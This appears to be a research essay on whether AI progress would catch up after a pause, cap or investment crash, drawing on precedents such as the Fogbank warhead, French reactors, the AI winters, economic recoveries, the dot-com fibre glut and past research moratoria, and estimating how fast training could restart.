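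The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready. This was a small sum compared with the warhead programme's total of around $3 billion.

Bad management also contributed. GAO found that the new factory opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay, and that managers had moved money away from the pilot plant, where staff could have relearned the process sooner. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore took the affair as proof of mismanagement, not of missing expertise. But the two explanations are compatible. Managers dropped an early plan for a substitute because they had made Fogbank before and were confident they could make it again, but they no longer had the people who could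 have told them how hard it was.

### Reactors after a gap in building

Nuclear power stations are a larger and more expensive example. France began building its previous series of reactors between 1984 and 1991, then started none until Flamanville 3 in 2007. The utility EDF planned to finish it in 2012. By 2019 the cost had more than tripled to €12.4 billion, according to Space War's *Audit raps French energy giant EDF over nuclear project*. The reactor joined the grid only in December 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *France's nuclear ambitions face hurdles*.

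Jean-Martin Folz, a former car-industry executive, investigated the project for EDF. In 2019 he reported a general loss of skill at EDF, its suppliers and the inspectors. Specialists had retired and unused expertise had decayed, even though France was still running and maintaining its old reactors. The loss was worst in welding. In 2010 Areva, which supplied the reactor, found defects in 80 percent of one set of welds on the lid of the reactor vessel.

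Two reactors of the same design at Taishan in China took a little over nine years each to build, compared with 17 for Flamanville. China had been building reactors steadily for about 20 years and had plenty of qualified welders. The comparison overstates the effect of the gap in French reactor building, though, because Taishan's builders started later and learned from mistakes in Europe, and because Folz also blames unfinished designs, changing rules and an unrealistic budget for the French delays.

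Another reactor design, the American AP1000, gives a different result. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first AP1000s in China took almost as long to build as the pair at Vogtle in Georgia. American builders had been through a long gap and Chinese builders had not, so unfamiliarity with the new design seems to have delayed both countries more than lost skill delayed the Americans. China's second series then reached its construction milestones in 48 percent less time. An AI developer that returned after a halt with a new kind of chip and untried training methods would likewise have trouble unrelated to lost know-how.

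### The AI winters

AI research has been through two slumps, known as the AI winters. In the early 1970s the field fell far short of what it had promised. After a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government ended support for AI at most universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA moved money to projects with clearer military uses. Funding returned around 1980 with a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The boom began to collapse in 1987, along with the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs.

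Many researchers continued their work under other names, such as machine learning or informatics, and others took ordinary software jobs. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, were out of favour for long periods, even when the rest of the field had money. A few groups kept working on them, including those led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

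The main ideas survived in print. Backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each number in a neural network, became widely known in 1986, and LeCun applied it to image recognition in 1989. In 2012 Hinton and two students combined these ideas with a large collection of labelled photographs and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network in less than a week on two gaming GPUs. The long wait was due more to a lack of data and computing power than to forgotten methods. The practical know-how that faded was mostly for approaches that lost out, such as designing computers for expert systems, and few people have needed it since.

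The AI winters are a fairly good guide to how an investment crash would affect ideas, but a poor guide to how it would affect large engineering teams, because AI had no teams of the present size then. During the winters, a professor with a few students was free to work close to the frontier. A ban on capability research would prohibit even this small-scale work.

### The craft of large training runs

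Training a frontier model is largely practical engineering work. Meta's Llama 3 run broke down several times a day. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, training repeatedly went off course, and engineers had to go back to a saved copy and continue with different settings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, restarted a 2025 run after a trillion tokens because its software had set random numbers incorrectly across chips. Someone who has seen such a fault before can find it much faster. Some faults appear only at scale, as Patel and Han pointed out. Few people have seen these because few companies can afford the largest runs.

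But Meta and Hugging Face both published what went wrong, so others can learn from it. A training run is also much easier to study than a bomb. Engineers can record almost everything about a run, rewind it to a saved copy and try again, whereas weapons designers could not put instruments inside a device without stopping it from working. And while the Fogbank engineers had to recreate the old product first, a lab that still has its old model's weights can improve on that model without recreating it.

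The skill is also new, which suggests that people can acquire it fairly quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 model was close to the frontier. But xAI did this with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs, so its speed shows how fast a company can build a team when experienced people are available, which they might not be after a long ban.

How many researchers the field would keep during a long halt depends on where those who leave their labs go. The venture capital firm SignalFire put two-year staff retention in 2025 at 80 percent for Anthropic and 67 percent for OpenAI. At those rates, a lab would have between 55 and 72 percent of its original team after three years. During a boom, many of those who leave join rival labs, so the field keeps their skills. In a halt, they would have to go elsewhere, but more might stay because fewer rivals would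 be bidding for them.

Some work that maintains these skills would continue. Under a cap, people would still train smaller models, and even under a full research halt, companies serving customers would need engineers to run large clusters. France's experience suggests that such work helps only in part, since decades of maintaining reactors did not preserve the skill of building them.

AI systems may make the biggest difference to how much know-how survives a long halt. Current models learn from examples and can pick up skills that nobody has spelled out. This weakens the case for treating tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human skill into machines, as MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably did when programmers wrote the rules by hand. The code that models write for the labs also leaves a record that a successor can search, and a saved model remains available after researchers retire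 or change jobs.

An AI model with access to a lab's written records may still lack what engineers decided in conversation and never wrote down, and the people who could notice its mistakes might have left. A lab would be wise to have its models and staff document a few large runs before a halt, including the failures. It could also let them practise on the largest runs the rules allow, as the Fogbank team should have done at its pilot plant.

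### Which halts would cause a lasting loss

A halt of a year or two would probably do little permanent damage if companies kept paying their staff. People would be out of practice and might need some months to get back up to speed. An investment crash could do more harm in the same time, because bankrupt companies dissolve whole teams at once and may not preserve their internal records. Most of the people laid off would still be in mid-career, though, and a well-funded company could hire them.

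After three to five years without frontier research, a lab would probably have to rebuild its large-run team around a minority of veterans. With saved code, weights and capable AI assistants, rebuilding seems likely to take from a few months to a year or so, rather than the eight years that Fogbank took. Under a cap, the loss would be smaller and would mainly be knowledge of the very largest runs.

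Only a ban that lasted well over a decade and stopped both small-scale research and the use of AI systems to do it would come close to the loss that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. The exception is a halt that closes chip factories. Chipmaking skills depend on physical processes, specialised suppliers and workers who learn on the line, much as Fogbank and reactor welding did, and a saved model can't replace a supplier that has gone out of business. A few years without production could therefore set chipmaking back for longer than the same halt would set back model training.

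## Whether economies and investment return to trend after a shock

An investment crash would cut off most of the money flowing into AI, and some of it might never come back. Economists have argued for decades over whether an economy grows unusually fast after a recession until output is where it would have been without the recession, or returns to its old growth rate from a lower level. For AI, the first outcome corresponds to full catch-up and the second to full delay.

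### Two models

Let y be the logarithm of output, so that steady percentage growth gives a straight line. In one model, output follows a fixed trend and shocks push it away only for a while:

y(t) = a + g × t + u(t)

u(t) = ρ × u(t−1) + e(t)

Here a is the starting level, g is the yearly growth rate, u(t) is the gap between output and its trend in year t, and e(t) is a new shock. The number ρ is the share of last year's gap that remains this year. It can be 0 or more but must be less than 1. The other model is a random walk with drift:

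y(t) = y(t−1) + g + e(t)

In this model, output grows each year from the previous year's level, so a shock changes output in every later year, and there is no trend line for it to return to.

Suppose output starts at 100, normally grows by 3 percent a year, and falls 10 percent below its expected level in year 1. The table sets ρ at 0.5, so half of the remaining gap closes each year.

| Year | No shock | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
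|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 103.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 2 | 106.1 | 100.6 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 109.3 | 106.4 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 111.1 | 101.3 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 115.2 | 104.3 |

If output returns to a fixed trend, it grows by 8.6 percent in year 2, almost three times the usual rate, and the loss is nearly gone by year 5. If it follows a random walk, output stays permanently 10 percent below where it would have been without the shock, and it reaches every later level about three and a half years late.

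The same percentage loss sets a fast-growing quantity back by much less time than a slow-growing one. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and at that pace a lasting 10 percent loss would put it only about five weeks behind. For AI, slower growth after a crash would therefore matter far more than losing some hardware during the crash.

### Recessions and financial crises

Economists once generally treated recessions as temporary dips below a trend. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, challenged that view with 14 yearly series for the United States, including output, employment, wages and share prices. For each series, they tested whether they could rule out a ρ of exactly 1, at which gaps never close and the first model becomes the second. They could rule it out only for the unemployment rate.

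Failing to rule out a random walk does not show that a series follows one. If ρ were 0.9, half of a gap would remain after six and a half years, and a few decades of data contain too few such recoveries to distinguish 0.9 from 1. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined the same evidence with statistics suited to small samples and found that, for many series, a random walk and a model that returns to trend describe the economy very differently. The choice of model therefore matters, though the data may not settle it.

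Simkins points out in *Business cycles, trends, and random walks in macroeconomic time series* that the answer also depends on how economists draw the trend. Pierre Perron tested this by allowing the trend to break once, usually at the crash of 1929, and found that most of the economic series he studied then returned to it. If Perron is right, the effects of ordinary recessions fade, but a rare and very large shock can move the trend itself. A crash that stopped frontier training might well be a shock of that size for the AI industry.

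Studies of many countries give clearer results because they cover many more crises. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) estimated how growth after a crisis differs from normal growth and added up the differences. If economies caught up, a few years of extra growth would cancel the initial fall. They found no significant rebound after financial crises, though countries regained part of the output they lost in civil wars. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), they estimated the lasting loss across 190 countries at 10 percent after a banking crisis and 5 percent after a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country runs short of the foreign money it needs for imports and debts.

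Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, objected that small errors in this method's growth equation can build up from year to year and badly distort the result. They instead estimated the loss at each later date directly, and also found a loss of around 10 percent for banking crises, with little sign of recovery.

Ordinary recessions can leave lasting losses too. *Inflation and Activity* (Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, 2015) compares output after 122 recessions in 23 countries over 50 years with the trend before each recession. In about two-thirds of cases, output stayed below the old trend. In about half of those, the gap kept widening, which means growth had slowed.

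Economists call this kind of lasting damage hysteresis. The term comes from physics and refers to an effect that outlasts its temporary cause, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is gone. In a long slump, unemployed people lose skills and contacts, and companies cancel research that would have led to new products.

But output can stay below its old trend without hysteresis. The event that caused a recession, such as a permanent rise in the price of oil, may also have lowered the trend. Blanchard and colleagues therefore looked separately at recessions that central banks deliberately caused to reduce inflation, and still found lasting losses after many of them. The old trend may also have been too optimistic, and Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of excessive optimism before financial crises. The blog post *How Strong is the Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers Evidence for Hysteresis?*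 questions this evidence using simulated recessions, in which the share followed by lower output depends heavily on assumptions about trends and shocks.

AI investment may also be based on excessive optimism. If a crash came because customers wanted much less AI than companies had planned for, part of the earlier growth in spending was a mistake, and there would be no reason to expect spending to return to its old path. If demand for AI held up and the crash came because lenders ran into trouble elsewhere, the old path would be a better guide to future spending.

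### Why bombed cities recovered

The effects of physical destruction can fade quickly. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and two-thirds of their productive capacity. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) compared population growth in 303 Japanese cities during and after the war. About 80 percent of these cities had suffered little or no bombing. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain.

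Their equation for the shocks is the same as the one for u(t) above, and the coefficient they estimated equals ρ − 1. A value of 0 would mean the damage was permanent, and −1 would mean it had disappeared by the end of the period. For 1947 to 1960, the estimate was −1.05. When they allowed for each city's growth before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. A typical bombed city therefore regained its old share of the population within 15 to 20 years. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its pre-war growth trend. Government reconstruction money contributed little to the recovery.

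This result covers only the relative sizes of cities, so we can't infer from it whether Japan as a whole made up for its wartime losses. Recovery wasn't automatic elsewhere. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a later study found a similar pattern in West German cities but a different one in East Germany, which had come under a communist government.

Owners rebuild destroyed capital quickly because what remains makes it valuable. Suppose that output depends on capital and labour in the way textbooks often assume:

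output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If half of the capital disappears and all the workers remain, output falls by only 21 percent, while an additional machine adds 59 percent more output than it would have before the loss. Investors can therefore earn high returns by replacing what was lost, and they already know that people wanted it.

A financial crisis leaves machines intact, but there is often too little demand to use them fully, so an additional machine earns little. Banks that have lost money lend less, and companies use their income to repay debt. Investors may also struggle to tell which borrowers are sound. An AI crash would do this kind of damage, whereas an earthquake or a war that destroyed chip factories during a boom would be closer to the bombing.

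### The dot-com crash and unused fibre

The closest precedent for an AI investment crash is the end of the telecom boom in 2000. The US Federal Reserve discusses the comparison in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, investment in data centres may soon grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s.

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre across continents and under oceans. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was roughly doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through one strand, each carrying its own data, so every strand could carry far more than its owner had planned.

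By common estimates, companies were using less than 5 percent of the long-distance fibre in the United States after the crash. Wholesale prices for network capacity fell by around 90 percent on many of the busiest routes. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought a controlling stake for $250 million. American telecom companies invested nearly $120 billion in 2000 but only about half as much in 2003.

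Growth in internet use barely slowed. The equipment maker Cisco estimated that traffic grew more than twentyfold between 2000 and 2005, so it was still close to doubling every year. The number of internet users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to one billion in 2005 and two billion in 2010. The fibre was already in the ground, and its new owners had paid so little that they could sell capacity cheaply. This helped make services such as YouTube, which started in 2005, affordable to run.

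Internet use stayed close to its trend, but investment in the networks fell far below its trend and stayed there. Yearly spending by American telecom companies did not pass $100 billion again until 2022, when a dollar bought much less than it had in 2000. The Nasdaq share index fell 78 percent from its peak and did not regain that peak until 2015. The low investment in networks did little harm to users because companies had built so much of the network before it was needed.

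### What would return after an AI crash

Installed chips and published methods would be the equivalent of the fibre, though chips stay useful for far fewer years. Buildings and grid connections last longer, so a later investor could fill an empty data centre with new chips without waiting for power.

Some new capacity would arrive even after investors lost confidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports the Federal Reserve's count of seven large technology companies' financial commitments beyond their ordinary debts. These include more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet started and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay even for what it doesn't use. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most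 of it was the seven companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4 percent was guarantees for other companies. If the seven stayed solvent and kept to their contracts, suppliers would keep delivering data centres and equipment for some time.

The money for the next round of projects is less certain. Matt Brill, a bond manager at Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of AI. Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing between January and October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon took in $42.4 billion from its operations in its quarter to September and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Cash from operations could therefore have covered at most 55 percent of that spending, with the rest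 coming from borrowing or savings.

This is still a better position than most telecom builders were in, since few of them had another large business to support them. Amazon could keep building at a reduced rate with money from its retail business and existing cloud customers, though a crash would shrink that income too. The cloud companies may also need less outside money later. *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (CFi.CN, 2026) forecasts that their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, will reach a low of minus $200 billion in 2027 and then recover as spending growth slows. If a crash came after that, they would be less dependent on lenders.

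After a crash, smaller data centre developers would probably wait longest for credit to return, because lenders already treat them with more caution. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) describes high interest rates and a special credit-rating provision on debt for a project in Norway that Anthropic is backing. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to get financing. Frontier AI developers that rent computing from such companies might then have to turn to the large cloud companies instead.

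How long credit stayed scarce would depend partly on who had taken the losses. The dot-com crash hit shareholders and bondholders hard but left the large American banks sound, and the 2001 recession lasted only eight months. The 2008 crisis crippled banks and did lasting damage to output. The Federal Reserve's figures for AI show exposure among both investors and banks. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt of data-centre developers, but the largest US banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities. That total includes much more than AI loans, so it far exceeds what the banks could lose in an AI crash. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that investors may sell more heavily when they can't tell where the risk lies. That uncertainty could also delay their return.

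### What flat budgets would cost

Even if the banks stayed sound, growth at the frontier would still require someone to fund ever larger projects. Training budgets have been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose a crash holds them flat for three years while chips and algorithms keep improving as before. Chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year and, on a cautious estimate, algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of the usual 15-fold. Because these quantities multiply, progress measured in orders of magnitude would still run at about 55 percent of its old speed. Frontier models would fall behind the old trend by a little over five months each year, or about 16 months in total. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the total would be about 13 months.

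The true delay would probably be longer, because a crash would also reduce spending on experiments and on the next generation of chips. In the economists' random-walk model, budgets would start growing at their old rate again from the lower level, and the 13 to 16 months of delay would remain. In their other model, budgets would return to the old trend line, so developers would have to make up three missed years of growth by spending 43 times as much on a training run as they otherwise would. Few investors would pay for that soon after losing money on smaller projects, and the telecom companies never managed a comparable increase. A government that wanted frontier AI for its own security might be more willing to pay.

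Investors returned to the internet after 2002, but they favoured companies that used the networks over those that had built them. Google, for example, went public in 2004. After an AI crash, investors might likewise return first to companies that find profitable uses for existing models. Those companies' revenue could eventually justify larger training runs. Until then, AI use could grow quickly while the best models improved more slowly than before the crash.

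## Whether other technologies caught up after being held back

An economy's recovery from a shock is weak evidence about how a single technology will progress after being held back. If overhangs are common, there should be another technology that was stopped by a war or a ban while the things it depended on kept improving, and that leapt forward once the obstacle was gone. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for such cases and found no clear example.

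### Several hundred graphs and one near miss

Heninger looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, a flat stretch, and then fast growth back to the old trend. A match counted only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. The definitions were deliberately loose, so progress could mean lower cost, higher production or better performance, and an input could be anything from engines or steel to general industrial capacity.

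Heninger took most of the data from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, usually with cost and production over time. Heninger also used 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology, looked through several hundred graphs in all, and considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The land speed record was the closest match. Progress stopped in 1939 because factories switched to war production during the Second World War, and apart from a record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite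 reach the trend of 1920 to 1940 before progress stopped again.

Heninger gives this case little weight because so little money was involved. The most expensive record cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and with more money at stake someone might have built a jet car sooner, making progress smoother. That is a fair point about a technology anyone is free to work on, but under a ban even rich companies would have to wait, and their money would help them move quickly once it was lifted.

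The graph for optical cables looked most like an overhang, but nobody had held the technology back. Many technologies improve along S-shaped curves, in which a new design improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then slows as it nears its limits, until engineers find another design. Each new generation of cable usually required one important change, but the fourth required three that had to work together, so it came late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators also went through three S-curves between 1930 and 2010. A flat stretch followed by a jump is therefore weak evidence of an overhang unless we know what caused the flat stretch.

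Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, looked like a more promising case. Industrial methods improved during the ban and other countries kept making alcohol, so production should have been cheaper when it ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs. But the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, so consumption is a poor measure of production costs.

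Heninger's last argument is that people don't expect nuclear power to return to its old cost trend. American reactors got cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules drove the cost up. Advocates of nuclear power say looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, about what they cost in the 1960s. Extending the old trend to 2023 would make them a million times cheaper, which nobody predicts. The comparison is not very informative, because the trend is based on four years of data and Heninger accepts that it would probably have ended anyway. Also, if costs were falling because builders were gaining experience, they stopped gaining it when they stopped building.

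### How much a missing precedent proves

The study's one-word summary is "No", but its milder conclusion is that an overhang in AI is plausible and would be bad, though we shouldn't expect one by default. How well the graphs support even this conclusion depends on how many fair tests they contained, meaning pauses in which outsiders stop a technology, its inputs keep improving and the restriction then disappears. If catch-up followed half of all fair tests, a search covering ten independent ones would find no catch-up only about once in a thousand times, while a search covering two would find none a quarter of the time. Heninger mentions many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but doesn't count how many were fair tests. There were probably very few, because governments seldom lift a ban completely.

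A reader commenting on the AI Impacts study raised a different objection. Progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so a ban stops what drives progress. AI might instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development paused. If so, most of the several hundred graphs are poor guides to AI.

The growth rates given earlier for chips, budgets and algorithms give a rough estimate of how much this objection matters. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper chips account for about a seventh of the growth in effective compute. If nothing else improved during a three-year halt, developers could jump ahead by about five months' worth of progress when it ended. If compute budgets also kept growing at their previous rate, the jump would be about 22 months. Both estimates assume that developers can use the extra compute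 immediately, and leave out any later gain in research speed.

So the objection is right that AI depends on compute, but cheaper chips alone would not produce much catch-up. The land speed record was also a more favourable case for catch-up than AI, because racing cars were only ever a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record-breaking could not slow engine development.

AI Impacts also suggests that bans reduce hype. Investors can return quickly once a ban ends, but people who have changed careers take longer. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023 because AI companies earn large revenues from existing models.

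### Research moratoria that ended

Scientific moratoria are closer to an AI pause in that researchers or governments stopped the work because they thought it might be dangerous. Recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different species, is the best-known case. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg held back from putting such DNA into bacteria after a colleague warned of the risk. Others carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had done the first cloning experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking everyone to stop.

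*Trust in Science* says the letter covered only experiments that gave bacteria certain new resistance or toxin genes and those that used DNA from animal viruses. Researchers everywhere complied. After the Asilomar conference in February 1975 they could resume much of the work under strict conditions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules needed revising within six months but barely changed for two and a half years, while the research under them kept expanding. New rules in January 1979 exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others.

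The recombinant DNA moratorium slowed progress briefly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes biologists racing to clone genes by the early 1980s. Nobody seems to have measured whether output rose above its earlier trend. That would be hard to do because the first cloning experiment came only about a year before the moratorium, so there was hardly a trend to compare with.

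Gain-of-function research gives viruses or other organisms new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, and in January 2012, during the resulting controversy, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In October 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the US government stopped funding experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

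The US health department ended its part of the funding pause on 19 December 2017, but replaced it with a demanding review. Grens, in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens*, quotes the NIH director as saying that only a very few laboratories could do the work. There was apparently no rush to make up for lost time, as the department reviewed only four proposals in the next seven years. It approved revised versions of two that the pause had frozen, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth.

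But the number of reviews may understate how much research was done. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might fall under the policy. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was never reviewed. Published papers don't settle the question. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022, but these include work that weakens pathogens and work on many organisms the pause didn't cover. Here too, nobody seems to have compared output after the pause with the earlier trend.

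A third restriction began on 9 August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tracked papers that cited the field's early discoveries. They estimated what would have happened without the policy from citations in RNA interference, a young field of genetics that the limits didn't affect. American output fell 35 to 40 percent behind the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

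Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect after an early lag. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, the same share as in RNA interference. The early lag is hard to measure precisely from publications because only 42 papers on these cells appeared worldwide in the field's first five years.

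In both studies, the recovery began well before the government lifted the limits in March 2009. Researchers at elite universities found other funders, and several states set up their own programmes, with state funding reaching $250 million in 2007. Almost 30 percent of the American papers had co-authors abroad, mostly in countries with looser rules. Because the scientists were working around the restriction, the case provides little evidence about what happens when a restriction ends. The case resembles a national limit on AI research that leaves companies free to raise money or work elsewhere.

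### What a good precedent would need

A case should meet three conditions to test the overhang argument. Something other than technical difficulty must have halted the use of a technology that was already improving steadily. An important input must have kept improving during the halt. The restriction must have ended suddenly and almost completely. We would also need comparable measurements from before and after the halt.

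| Case | Halted for non-technical reasons | Input that kept improving | Sudden and full release | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Yes, by war | Engines | No, jets became available gradually | Two-year burst that fell short of the trend |
| Prohibition | Yes | Industrial methods | Largely | No usable cost data |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, but only some experiments | Related laboratory methods | No, strict rules followed | Not measured against a trend |
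| Gain-of-function funding | Yes, in the US | Gene-editing tools | No, a strict review followed | Not measured against a trend |
| Embryonic stem cells | Partly | Stem cell science in general | No, recovery came first | Output returned to about the expected level |

Naval treaties come closer to a full test than most of these cases. In 1922 the main naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which nearly stopped the building of new battleships and limited the few still built. Aircraft improved greatly over the following years, and the limits ended in 1936. By one count, the US Navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, much of it in aircraft carriers.

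When a reader suggested this case, Heninger looked into it and decided the data were too poor to use. Some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten, and the totals mixed warships with support vessels. Better data might not have helped much, because countries build navies in response to threats. The United States would have built a huge fleet during the war even if it had never signed a treaty. An AI pause that ended because of a war or a foreign rival's breakthrough would raise the same difficulty, because emergency government spending could speed up progress even if no overhang had built up.

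The other close candidate comes from AI itself. In 2012, neural networks succeeded on GPUs built for video games. This is evidence that AI can quickly make use of hardware developed for something else. It isn't evidence that AI would return to an earlier trend after a ban, because no one had banned neural networks and a lack of data had also held them back.

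## How fast training can scale up after a restart

No precedent shows how quickly an AI developer could use a larger stock of chips to train a better model, but the work is familiar enough to estimate. Suppose governments lift a cap on large training runs overnight, and a developer that kept buying chips wants to train a model with ten times as much compute as its last one. It has to complete the steps in this table, some of which can overlap.

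| Step | Time needed | Possible before the cap ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Free chips from other uses | Weeks for the developer's own chips, about six months to buy more | Partly |
| Connect them for training | Little if the network exists, about five months in a new building | Yes |
| Secure power | None at an existing site, 1 to 3.6 years for a new 1 GW site | Yes |
| Prepare data and training tasks | Perhaps three to six months | Yes |
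| Tune methods at intermediate sizes | Perhaps one to six months | Only up to the cap |
| Train the model | About three months, seldom more than nine | No |
| Test and deploy | Weeks to months | No |

The times for data and tuning are rough guesses, because developers don't publish them. The others draw on Epoch AI's data.

A developer could move its own chips from serving customers to training within weeks if it accepted the lost revenue. Buying up to $1 billion worth of GPUs takes about half a year, according to Epoch AI. Either way, the chips may lack the network connections that training needs. A chip that serves customers only has to exchange data with the few others running the same copy of the model, whereas in conventional training all the chips combine their results at every update. Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing a data centre's roof and starting operation, which covers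 fitting out the building, installing the racks and connecting the network. Adding a training network to a building already full of machines might take about as long.

Getting power takes the longest for a developer that doesn't already have it. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt (GW). Under a cap, developers would keep building data centres for their customers and could have the power ready when the cap ended. After a crash or a ban on new data centres, they might have to wait years for power.

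Under a cap, staff could also collect data and write practice tasks in advance, whereas a ban on all capability research would delay that work until the ban ended. Epoch AI notes that companies often take weeks or months to announce a model after training ends. A developer that had everything else ready could therefore release a much larger model about five months after the cap ended, while one that still had to build a site might need two to four years.

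### Fitting a run into the available power

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch had projected that it would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

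A training run that needs more power than one site can supply must be split across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run at 23 sites near gas power stations in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The model would read a batch of text before each update. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch, and the sites would then combine their results. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens would take about five seconds to process and less than a quarter of a second to combine, so the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. It could do 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large site where they can get one, because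 it is simpler and has fewer points of failure.

Sites can use much slower connections if they combine results less often. In Decoupled DiLoCo, several groups of chips train their own copies of a model, and a central program merges the changes piece by piece without waiting for late groups. Google DeepMind (2026) used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the capacity in Epoch AI's plan. Frontier models are far larger, so this is only weak evidence that the method would work for them.

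Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because each attempt at a practice task is independent of the others. The sites only have to exchange the results and the updated model. In *AuroraRL* (2026), each update changes only about 1 percent of the model's weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sent only the changes, which cut traffic by a factor of up to about 100 without affecting the training.

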